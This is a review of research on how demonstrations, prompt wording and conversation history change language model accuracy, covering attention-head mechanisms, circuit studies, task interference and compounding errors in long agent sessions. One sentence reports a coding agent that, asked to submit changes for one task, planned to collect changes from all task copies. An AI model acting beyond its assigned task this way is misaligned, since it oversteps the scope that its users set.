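Adding worked solutions to a prompt is a standard way to suggest a method to a model, but it can backfire with reasoning models, as Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *FROM HARM TO HELP*. They tested five open reasoning models on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for secondary-school students, and on a set of graduate-level science questions. For each question, they retrieved the most similar problems, with detailed solutions, from a collection of 114,000.

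Accuracy fell for every model on both tests, and fell further with more demonstrations. On AIME, one demonstration lowered accuracy by roughly 6% to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On the science questions, one demonstration lowered it by 1% to 5%, and three by 4% to 8%. Poor demonstrations probably don't explain the drop, because the solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, and two of the models tested had learned from solutions of the same kind.

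Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that similar wording leads a model to treat the new problem as the old one and copy its steps. In their example, the demonstration splits the digits 1 to 8 into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem asks about eight-digit numbers made from the same digits and divisible by 22, and the model again looks for two sums of 18. Divisibility by 11 does require the digits in odd positions and those in even positions to add up to 18 each, so this isn't a very clear case of harmful copying. According to the researchers, the model overlooked that the last digit also has to be even.

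The second explanation is that models fail to adapt a useful method. One demonstration lists all the neighbouring pairs to solve a problem in which no two neighbours may be chosen. The new problem forbids choosing any chair together with both of its neighbours. Listing neighbours would help here too, but the model instead applied the demonstration's stricter rule against choosing any two neighbours.

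A demonstration can affect both the reasoning and the answer that follows from it:

> probability of this reasoning and answer = (probability of the reasoning, given the question and demonstrations) × (probability of the answer, given the question, reasoning and demonstrations)

The researchers first removed the demonstrations after the model had written its reasoning, to stop them from directly affecting the second factor. This recovered only some of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the reasoning itself was also worse.

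Their fuller fix, Insight-to-Solve, has the model first compare the demonstration with the new question and note the differences. The model then writes down which ideas from the worked solution should carry over, and solves the new problem with those notes but without the solution. An extended version adds rounds of criticism and revision. The table gives accuracy on AIME and includes a simpler use of extra computation, which is to solve the problem several times and take the most common answer.

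| Model | No demonstrations | Insight-to-Solve | With revision | Vote of 3 | Vote of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0% | 41.3% | 42.7% | 39.3% | 44.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0% | 48.0% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 52.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0% | 54.0% | 60.0% | 51.3% | 62.0% |

Wang and colleagues treat a vote of three as comparable in computation to the basic method, and a vote of 32 as roughly comparable to the extended method. In these comparisons, the basic method was 1 to 3 points better than voting and the extended method was slightly worse, although it did better on the science questions for two of the three models. The repair clearly prevents the harm, but much of its advantage over using no demonstrations could come from the extra computation.

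Demonstrations don't harm every model. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that strong ordinary models mostly ignored worked solutions to mathematics problems. Demonstrations had seemed to help on one benchmark because the scoring program took the last number in a response as the answer, and the demonstrations led models to put the answer last. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, an instruction alone usually worked at least as well as one with demonstrations. Replacing half the words in the demonstrations with "XXX" made little difference to the Qwen2.5 models. Some weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, performed better with the worked solutions.

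The number of demonstrations may matter too. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that large numbers of worked solutions helped mainly reasoning models. This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, who used up to three demonstrations. Lin and Lee's theory, in which a few examples can mislead a model and more can correct it, could explain both results, but the two studies also used different prompts, so this is only one possible explanation. Both studies report that similar questions don't necessarily call for similar methods. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, choosing demonstrations with similar questions worked for simpler tasks but not for reasoning.

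Stronger models also seem less distracted by irrelevant material. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added distracting statements to eight logic demonstrations and shuffled their premises, but kept the solutions correct. On hard problems, accuracy fell by 9.3% for Qwen2.5-14B and 4.9% for Qwen2.5-72B, but by no more than about 2% for stronger recent models.

### Surface cues and content cues

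A surface cue changes only the wording or layout, while a content cue changes which answer is right or which method works best. The clearest way to separate them is to change one and keep the other the same.

The altered riddles differ in content from the originals but look almost the same. In many cases the models changed their reading to fit the new content, but the familiar surface often kept them from doing so. The made-up words gave a similar result for answers, since the closest example determined what Pythia wrote even though the prompt required something else.

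*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* tested models on classic probability puzzles retold as different stories with the same underlying structure. Many models failed to apply the reasoning they had used on the original puzzles, so the familiar wording had helped prompt the right method. Some stronger models identified the original puzzle in the new story, so it is hard to tell how much of their success came from recall.

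Not every change in presentation has this effect. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models sums such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the shortcut is to ignore the two sevens. Showing the models harder sums first didn't change the number of steps in their correct solutions, but asking for step-by-step reasoning raised that number from one to three. The study used only 12 problems and models from 2024, so it is weak evidence that order doesn't matter, but it does show that a general instruction can change how a model works through a problem.

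Recent models can also respond to content in an unfamiliar form. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), models had to infer from a sequence of fruit names how the fruits were connected, then name the fruit two steps to the right. With 32 demonstrations and extended reasoning off, GPT-6.1-Terra was right more than 80% of the time. It and two other commercial models did clearly worse when the researchers shuffled the sequence in the question, so they must have used the order of the names and not just ruled out unlikely fruits.

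Both kinds of cue can trigger a switch. Surface cues seem to have the most influence when a prompt closely resembles a famous problem or a nearby example, and content cues have more influence in stronger models. Extended reasoning may also favour content cues, but this is less certain because the best direct comparison found a gain of only about three points. General ability does not reliably predict which cues an individual model will follow, since Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on the genuine riddles but more than 50 points apart on the altered ones.

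## Does a different prompt set off a different mechanism inside the model?

The large-model experiments described so far changed a prompt and recorded the answer. If the answer changes, the new prompt may have engaged different components of the model, or the same components may have responded differently. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which happened.

### Heads, ablation and patching

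Each attention layer has many attention heads that work in parallel. As the model processes a token, each head gives a weight to every token so far and gathers information mainly from those with high weights. The head then adds this information to the current token's internal state, a long list of numbers that later layers use. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in total.

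Ablation means switching a component off, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average output over many prompts. If accuracy falls, the component was contributing something. Removing any part of a network can do some damage, so careful studies also remove the same number of randomly chosen heads for comparison.

Patching means replacing a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. For example, the prompt "Japan:" alone doesn't specify a task. If inserting an attention head's output from prompts about capital cities makes the model answer "Tokyo", that output carries information about the task.

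### Heads that copy and heads that summarize a task

Induction heads were the first proposed explanation of in-context learning at the level of individual heads. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, argued that they were its main source. An induction head completes repeated patterns with the help of another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the context contains "apple bird" and, much later, "apple" again:

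1. At "bird", the earlier head attends to the token just before it and adds to the state of "bird" the information that "apple" preceded it.
2. At the second "apple", the induction head attends to tokens that "apple" preceded, and so to "bird".
3. The induction head raises the probability that "bird" comes next.

This works for any pair of words, even if they never appeared together in training. But an induction head can only copy what is already in the context, so it can't complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

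Function vectors could explain how models answer such prompts. A function vector is a list of numbers that summarizes a task, and the attention heads that produce it are called function-vector heads. To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as naming capitals. The average keeps what the prompts have in common and mostly loses the individual answers. The researchers then take other prompts, shuffle the answers in the demonstrations so that they no longer show the task, and replace a head's output with its average. The head scores highly if this makes the correct answer much more probable. The function vector is the sum of the highest-scoring heads' average outputs.

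Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They ranked each model's heads by induction score and by function-vector score, then took the top 2% of each ranking. In seven models, no head was on both lists, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads ranked around the top 5% to 10% by induction score.

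That correlation affects the results of removing heads. Removing the top induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random ones. But when Yin and Steinhardt spared the induction heads that were also top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell about as much as it did with random heads removed. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially when they spared the top induction heads. The difference between the two kinds' effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model both mattered about equally.

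The choice of measure also explains much of the conflict with the earlier work. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On this measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the larger models. A long text repeats many names and phrases, which induction heads can copy, whereas few-shot tasks often need an answer that isn't in the prompt. Both measures fit the broad definition of in-context learning, but scores on them depend on different heads.

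### Does one kind of head grow out of the other?

Yin and Steinhardt also examined versions of the Pythia models saved during training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head.

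Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Another possibility is that function-vector heads do both jobs, and their induction scores fall because their attention becomes more varied. Yin and Steinhardt find this harder to reconcile with the damage caused by removing function-vector heads with low induction scores. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the stepping-stone idea doesn't explain.

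In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of making copying less useful during training. They trained one model with a billion weights normally. For another, they ignored the loss on every token it could have predicted by copying the continuation of an earlier pair of tokens, which was about 32% of the text. After 5,000 steps, the first model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the second only 13.3%. Ignoring the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

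The second model still learned tasks that copying can't solve, at about the same time as the normal model. On 34 such tasks, with the correct answer excluded from the demonstrations, its accuracy averaged 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the normal model. It also developed function-vector heads. It kept some weak induction heads, so copying may play some part, but a strong copying stage is apparently unnecessary.

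### Recognizing the labels and choosing between them

A model that classifies film reviews has to limit its answers to the labels in use and then pick the right one. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, call the first step "task recognition" and the second "task learning", and found that the two depend on largely different attention heads. They use these terms more narrowly than Lin and Lee do, since a model can identify the labels without recognizing a familiar task.

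Each label corresponds to a direction in the model's internal state, and moving the state in that direction makes the label more probable. A head scores highly for recognition if much of its output lies along the directions of the labels as a group. It scores highly for learning if that part of its output favours the correct label over the others.

The researchers tested Llama3-8B on seven classification datasets, with eight demonstrations per prompt. Removing the top 3% of recognition heads reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30% but the share of valid labels by only about 10%. In the film example, a model without its recognition heads would often answer with an unrelated word, while one without its learning heads would usually still answer "positive" or "negative" but be wrong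 more often.

Changing the prompt also changed which heads the answer depended on. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, leaving no meaningful mapping to learn, removing the learning heads made little difference. When they kept the texts intact but replaced the labels with arbitrary ones such as "0" and "1", the learning heads mattered as much as before, but removing the recognition heads had little effect, apparently because those heads promoted the original labels.

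Induction heads overlapped much more with recognition heads than with learning heads, and removing them had a similar effect to removing recognition heads. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter little for few-shot accuracy, but Yang, Cho and Inoue removed the top induction heads as a group, including many that also ranked highly for recognition. Yin and Steinhardt had shown that this kind of overlap can make induction heads look more important than they are.

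Instructions may also select between heads. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that could, depending on the instruction, either repeat a line of text or name a concept that researchers had inserted into its internal state. The paper suggests, only as a likely explanation, that each instruction engages its own set of heads and that models must do this kind of "mechanism selection" all the time.

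### Evidence that prompts for one task use different circuits

Two prompts can also ask for the same task in different ways. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which should end with "Mary". They varied the wording and whether the recipient's name came first or second in the opening pair. For each prompt that a model completed correctly, they traced which signals made each head attend where it did.

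In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 124 million weights, the circuits fell into two clear groups by the order of the names, and the wording made little difference. In Pythia-160M, they fell into many smaller groups by wording. So even two small models that do the same task can be sensitive to different features of the prompt.

The two groups in GPT-2 shared many components. In both, the same head moved the right name to the output, but it received different signals. If the right name came second, earlier heads marked it as the second item in a pair, and the head responded to that mark. If it came first, the head relied on more general cues about repeated structure. Another language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are less certain than the grouping. A multilingual model given prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese also reused components across languages,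 but often with signals specific to one language.

Another test is whether a circuit found on one version of a task also works on another. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks by changing their wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, then replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit and measured how much of the model's preference for the right answer remained. This measure, which they call faithfulness, is 1 if the circuit does as well as the whole model and 0 if it does no better than no circuit at all.

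| Task | Both circuits work on the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives an object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying what is in a given box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of variants | 43 | 86 | 7 |

In the box task, the prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one of the objects. Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

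The seven pairs in which neither circuit worked are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other. Repeated sequences, the standard task for studying induction, showed no such differences, so the variants don't all lead to separate mechanisms.

Instructions and demonstrations also set off partly different mechanisms. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) extracted function vectors from both kinds of prompt and found that the vectors came from only partly overlapping sets of attention heads. Using the two vectors together had complementary benefits, so they apparently don't carry exactly the same information.

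### Evidence that they share components

In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) found much more sharing when they looked for a different kind of head. They converted each head's output into words, using the same step that turns a model's final state into a prediction. Some heads produced a description of the task instead of an answer. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one head gave "cities" for both "The capital city of Japan is" and "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", and "companies" for a question about which company makes a product.

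The researchers call these lexical task heads. Across 17 simple tasks, instructions and demonstrations shared an average of 73% of the lexical task heads for a task, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly. The heads' outputs were also partly interchangeable. Patching average outputs from either kind of prompt into a prompt that named only the subject, such as "Japan:", improved accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, didn't have the same effect.

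Although different prompts share the same heads, accuracy on naming opposites varied by up to a factor of four between prompts. The researchers attribute this to prompts activating the heads to different degrees. Successful prompts activated more of the lexical task heads, and activated them more strongly, than failed ones did. For 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number or strength of active heads as the researchers added demonstrations. Strengthening these heads also made some failed prompts succeed, so the relationship is at least partly causal.

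A second task can also compete with the intended one. In one prompt, "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model was supposed to name each product's maker. But North Korea is both the maker of the Hwasong-6 missile and its country of origin, and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts with this ambiguous example activated the maker-naming heads less and the country-naming heads more than prompts with clear examples did. This is much like the weighted sum in the Bayesian account, though the experiment doesn't show that the heads compute probabilities.

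Lexical task heads accounted for only part of performance, between 10% and 90% depending on the task. The method can find only heads whose outputs translate into recognizable words. Its threshold is also low, since a head counts if one of its top ten words matches a list of task descriptions on at least 10% of prompts.

These findings are more compatible than they first appear. Davidson and colleagues compared function-vector heads, while Yang, Li and colleagues compared heads that produce task descriptions. A prompt could change the first set and leave most of the second unchanged. What counts as sharing matters too. The head that outputs the right name in GPT-2 is shared if we compare lists of heads, but it is part of two different circuits if we compare the signals it receives. (Singh and colleagues found something similar in a small network, where copying and recalling labels shared a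 second layer but used different first layers.)

### How far can these circuits be trusted?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a circuit recurs across examples of its task and whether it is specific to that task. They extracted circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, from five models. Some circuits consisted of attention heads and whole processing layers, and others of individual neurons, the small units within those layers. They used two methods that estimate the effect of patching each component without patching them one at a time.

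| | Heads and whole layers | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples | 78% to 89% | 4% to 5% |
| Extra accuracy lost when removing a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 to 5.4 points | 27 to 29 points |

Circuits made of heads and layers were consistent across examples but barely specific to their tasks. Removing an unrelated task's circuit did almost as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits were specific, but few of their neurons stayed the same from one example to the next. How much circuits appear to share therefore depends heavily on the size of the units, and also on the method used to find them. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and layers, while circuits that one of the methods found for different tasks shared an average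 of 56%.

Rai and colleagues mixed addition problems with box problems and searched for a single circuit. The one they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, even though circuits found on either task alone barely worked on the other or made things worse. A circuit can therefore pass the usual test while combining two mechanisms, so finding one circuit for a task doesn't show that the model has only one way of doing it.

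This weakens any claim that rests on overlap alone. The 73% figure is still informative because unrelated tasks often used different lexical task heads, and the patching tests also distinguished between tasks. Rai and colleagues also tested whether circuits worked on other variants, rather than only counting shared parts. But they used only one method for that comparison, and another might draw the boundaries differently. The largest model had 8 billion weights in Rai and colleagues' study and 4 billion in Li and Subramani's, so it is unclear how well the results apply to the largest current models.

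### Representing a structure without using it

A prompt can also change what a model represents without giving it a way to use that information. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) placed unrelated words on a grid and gave models a long random walk across it, in which each word was next to the previous one on the grid. Park and colleagues had already shown that a model's internal states for the words gradually come to resemble the grid's layout, with neighbouring words close together.

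Lepori and colleagues tested whether four open models could use this internal map. The models reliably continued the walk with a neighbouring word when it appeared as the start of their own reply. They did much worse when the walk appeared in the user's message and they had to give the next word in their reply, even though the map was about equally accurate in both cases.

The models also struggled to apply a rule to the grid, such as moving two steps down. Given ten or fewer examples of the rule, they reached about 40% accuracy at best on a four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt stated each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which could reason at length, sometimes did well when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The researchers call a representation "inert" if it is present in the model's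 internal state but doesn't affect the response.

Models may never have used the map to continue the walk. Arditi (2026) points out in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying is enough. Any word that followed "apple" earlier in the walk must be a neighbour of "apple", so an induction head that copies it will always promote a valid next word. After a long walk, Llama-3.1-8B assigned about 90% of its probability to valid next words. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 40%, while removing 32 random heads reduced it only to about 85%.

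Removing the induction heads did not destroy the map, but removing the heads that attend to the previous token did. Those heads mix information about the preceding word into each word's state, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Arditi produced a similar map just by taking 16 random lists of numbers and adding to each the average of its neighbours. This doesn't explain why the map becomes clear only after a long walk, since the previous-token heads are active from the start. But it could explain Lepori and colleagues' first result. When other tokens separate the walk from the reply, the latest token is no longer a word from the grid, so simple copying has nothing to match.

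Demonstrations can help a model use the map. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* used the fruit-name task described earlier, with demonstrations that each contained a complete walk and solved examples, with the fruits in new positions. The demonstrations improved accuracy in nine models from seven families. Lepori and colleagues had found no benefit from adding solved examples, but they used at most three examples and kept the words in the same positions.

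A probe, a simple formula trained to read the map from the model's internal state, was about equally accurate however many demonstrations the prompt contained, so the improvement didn't come from a better map. But the map was in a different part of the internal state when the prompt included demonstrations, and a probe trained on those prompts couldn't read it correctly when there were none. Erasing the map also harmed the answers more, relative to erasing random information, when the prompt included demonstrations, so the models were relying on it more, though still only partly. Some of the improvement also came from shortcuts, such as ruling out unlikely fruits.

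Demonstrations from different settings also helped with web tasks, the board game Othello and abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI tests. The researchers didn't trace the internal representations in these tasks, so the cause could be different. They scored the puzzles by the share of correctly coloured squares, and copying the input unchanged would already score 51% on the first version of the test and 57% on the second.

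### Does a change in behaviour imply a change in mechanism?

A change in behaviour doesn't require different components. Yang, Li and colleagues found heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produced the word "Python" on programming problems, and strengthened them while the model was completing JavaScript code. A small increase had no effect, but after a moderate one the model wrote Python 90% of the time. The researchers had changed only how strongly the heads were active. Changing the prompt could have a similar effect, and an observer who saw only the code might wrongly conclude that a separate mechanism had produced it.

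A model can also use different mechanisms to produce the same kind of answer. GPT-2 gave the correct name in every prompt that Franco and colleagues traced, although its circuits depended on the order of the names. If strategies are defined by their answers, this counts as one strategy with two mechanisms, at least on those prompts. The two circuits could still fail on different inputs, so matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem that a model tested with one prompt format will be reliable with another.

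## Do earlier tasks and earlier mistakes carry over to the next task?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the demonstrations. In a long conversation, the earlier questions and replies can also act as demonstrations, although nobody selected them for that purpose. So can the log of past actions that stays in the context of an agent, a model that carries out a task by taking actions and reading the results. If the conversation or log contains a different task or a mistake, the model's next answer may be worse.

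### Switching tasks within a conversation

*LLM Task Interference* (Gupta, Sheth and colleagues, 2024), an early study of this question, covered five datasets and 15 switches from one task to another. The researchers filled a conversation with six turns of one task, all with correct replies, and then asked a question from a different task. They measured the loss as the percentage change in accuracy compared with asking the same question with no history. The table shows the changes when the last question was about abstract algebra.

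| Earlier task | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | −10% | −8% | −19% | −23% |
| Answering questions about tweets | −14% | −8% | −12% | −8% |
| Judging film reviews | +2% | −9% | −13% | +12% |

Switches in the other direction did little harm. When the last task was to judge a film review, accuracy usually changed by less than 3%, and the largest loss was 5%. Many of the figures are uncertain; for example, GPT-3.5's 10% loss after news summaries had a margin of 11 points either way. Gupta and colleagues tried to predict which switches would reduce accuracy, but the length of the earlier replies didn't correlate with the loss, and the difference between the two tasks, as judged by language models, correlated only weakly.

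Newer models still show the effect, though its size depends on the comparison. Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, ran a similar test with images as well as text on GPT-4.1-mini and three open models. After five text-only examples, scores on image tasks were 19% to 43% lower than after five examples of the same image task. Switching from images to text lowered scores by only 1% to 8%. The number of examples is equal in this comparison, but examples of the right task can help the model, for instance by showing how short an answer should be. Part of the drop therefore comes from the absence of this help rather than from interference.

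A model can also recognize a switch and still fail to act on it. *Beyond Continuity* (2026) tested whether models recognize a change of topic and drop the old context. GPT-4o-mini was fairly good at recognizing the change but carried over far too much of the earlier conversation.

The best evidence from current models comes from coding agents. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave seven agents 200 programming tasks, each divided into stages. In one condition, the agent worked on a single task from start to finish. In the other, it worked on four other unfinished tasks from the same software project between stages. Each task had its own copy of the project's files, and every request named the copy to use, so work on one task couldn't damage the code for another.

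The interruptions lowered the share of tasks solved by 11.5 points on average. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5% to 38.0%. In one case, an agent that had to submit its changes for one task planned to collect changes from all the copies. One might expect similar tasks to be the easiest to confuse, but interruptions that involved the same directory of code cost 8.1 points and those that involved other directories cost 14.9. (The two groups contained different tasks, so this comparison is less secure.)

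Interrupted sessions used 4.5 to 11.1 times as many tokens as uninterrupted ones, and the main experiment had no uninterrupted sessions of equal length, so it can't separate the effect of switching tasks from the effect of a longer context. But the agents evidently could still do the work. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 31.5% of the interrupted tasks, and 47.0% with a plug-in that selected the history relevant to the current task and added notes on its progress. The higher rate is about the same as its rate without interruptions.

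### Errors that lead to more errors

All the earlier replies in Gupta and colleagues' conversations were correct. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when some are wrong in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any reasoning.

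All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

Some decline is inevitable, because small risks add up over a long sequence, as they did in the coin-flip tests. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would probably make a mistake within 69 turns. But the models did worse than their first-turn accuracy would predict, because their accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on.

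Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model correctly updated its own previous total, so the fall wasn't just one wrong total making all the later ones wrong. If the true total is 40, the model has reported 45, and the next word is worth 7, then 52 counts as correct.

The fall could have come from the longer context or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone had an effect. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, although the history stayed the same length. This tendency of a model to make more errors after reading its own earlier errors is called self-conditioning.

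Larger models were more accurate over long histories, but errors in those histories still lowered their accuracy. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion weights, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but became less accurate as the share of errors grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may predict more mistakes after a record full of them, and larger models are better at picking up such patterns. Sinha and colleagues compare this effect to reports that larger models' apparent personality shifts more during long conversations.

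It is harder to tell how often this happens in realistic work. The researchers read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning was involved in roughly 20% of those on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). However, an agent may repeat a mistake because it cannot do that step, whether or not it can see its earlier attempt.

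### Reasoning, checking and shorter histories

Extended reasoning removed self-conditioning in this task. With reasoning turned on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. One possible reason is that their training rewarded correct answers and not just likely continuations. Another is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn from scratch. The models' written reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers, which fits the second explanation.

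Errors in the history still lowered an ordinary model's accuracy when it was asked to reason step by step. Telling the Gemma 3 models to check their previous total before each update helped at first, but the checks filled up their context and accuracy later collapsed. The same instruction hardly helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the checks themselves.

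Shortening the history also helped. Gemma 3 12B lasted longer when its context held only the most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. This works for a running total because the next step needs only the latest total. A coding agent with only its last few actions in context would lose the user's request.

A summary can keep the necessary information without the old replies. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) had three older models track things such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns. With the full conversation in context, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns. When a program replaced the conversation with an exact summary of the current state, accuracy was 52 to 59 points higher. The summary was also shorter and corrected any earlier mistakes, so we can't tell which of these changes raised accuracy. A summary written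 by the model itself could contain mistakes.

For some tasks, a model may do better if it starts again without seeing its failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports that small code-writing models often wrote a nearly identical program when shown their own failed one. Asking a model to reflect on the failure first reduced these near-copies by about a third. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, still scored 6.1 points lower with reflection than when it started again. The 7-billion-weight model did equally well either way, but reflection took 2.5 times as much text.

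### Losing count while still adding correctly

A running total combines several skills, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one failed. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored them separately in a 400-step ledger task. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, read a record with a code and two numbers. It had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy the code and add the numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding.

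Without irrelevant text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, and the count went wrong in all 20 runs. The error rate for copying and adding barely changed, at 0.77% of steps without the irrelevant text and 0.58% with it. The count was more vulnerable than the sums because the model has to carry it forward from its own previous answer, whereas each new record contains everything needed for the sum. A single accuracy score for whole answers would have hidden this difference.

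Serval also introduced a mistake by adding 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier answers. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

This persistence differs from self-conditioning. The model was told to count upwards from its last answer, and did so correctly from a wrong starting point. Each of those later updates would be right under Sinha and colleagues' scoring. One mistake can therefore spoil a whole record without making the model more likely to make new ones.

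A further experiment tested whether the reminder would still work with irrelevant text before every record.

| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error in 200 steps |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant text | 15 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and a neutral note as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 |
| Irrelevant text and the correct count | 0 of 20 |

A single reminder after the first error was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, four stayed correct to the end and four recovered but later went wrong again. Most of the others recovered briefly or not at all. The reminders came from a program that had access to the true count, which a real agent would need some way to get.

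The error rate for recognizing duplicates rose from 0.19% in the first half of the task to 1.1% in the second, partly because some codes had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier and partly because the model began to report new codes as duplicates. The rate still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier mistake of any kind, but this left just five late errors on each of the two computers used.

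### Agents that stay close to their own record

A record of earlier results can restrict an agent's choices even if it contains no mistakes. In *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, search seven datasets for the best proteins, chemical reactions and materials. In each of ten rounds, the model saw the results so far and chose a few more candidates to test. A good search has to balance exploiting what already works and exploring candidates whose value is uncertain.

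The models explored very little. Their choices were closer to the candidates already in the prompt than those of every statistical method tested except one, which makes a single change to the best candidate found so far. Yet they mentioned exploring in 92% of their written reasoning. On two of three measures, a stronger stated intention to explore was unrelated to how much they explored, and explicitly telling them to explore made no difference.

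The researchers then gave the models a statistical tool that estimated each candidate's value and uncertainty, which helped somewhat. When the researchers also removed the past results from the prompt, so that the models could use them only through the tool, the models chose uncertain candidates about as often as a standard statistical method that takes deliberate risks. Their stated intentions also matched their choices better. Removing the results from the prompt made the models depend more on the tool's suggestions, which could explain some of the change.

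More exploration didn't reliably improve the results. Removing the history raised scores on some datasets and lowered them on others, with no clear overall difference. Staying near known candidates can work well if the best candidates are similar to each other, so relying on the history isn't always a fault.

Past choices can also make a model predictable when it should be random. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) studied a game in which a predictable player can be exploited, and a simpler task in which models had to choose between two letters with stated probabilities. In one version of the letter task, six models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, made ten choices in a row and could see their earlier ones.

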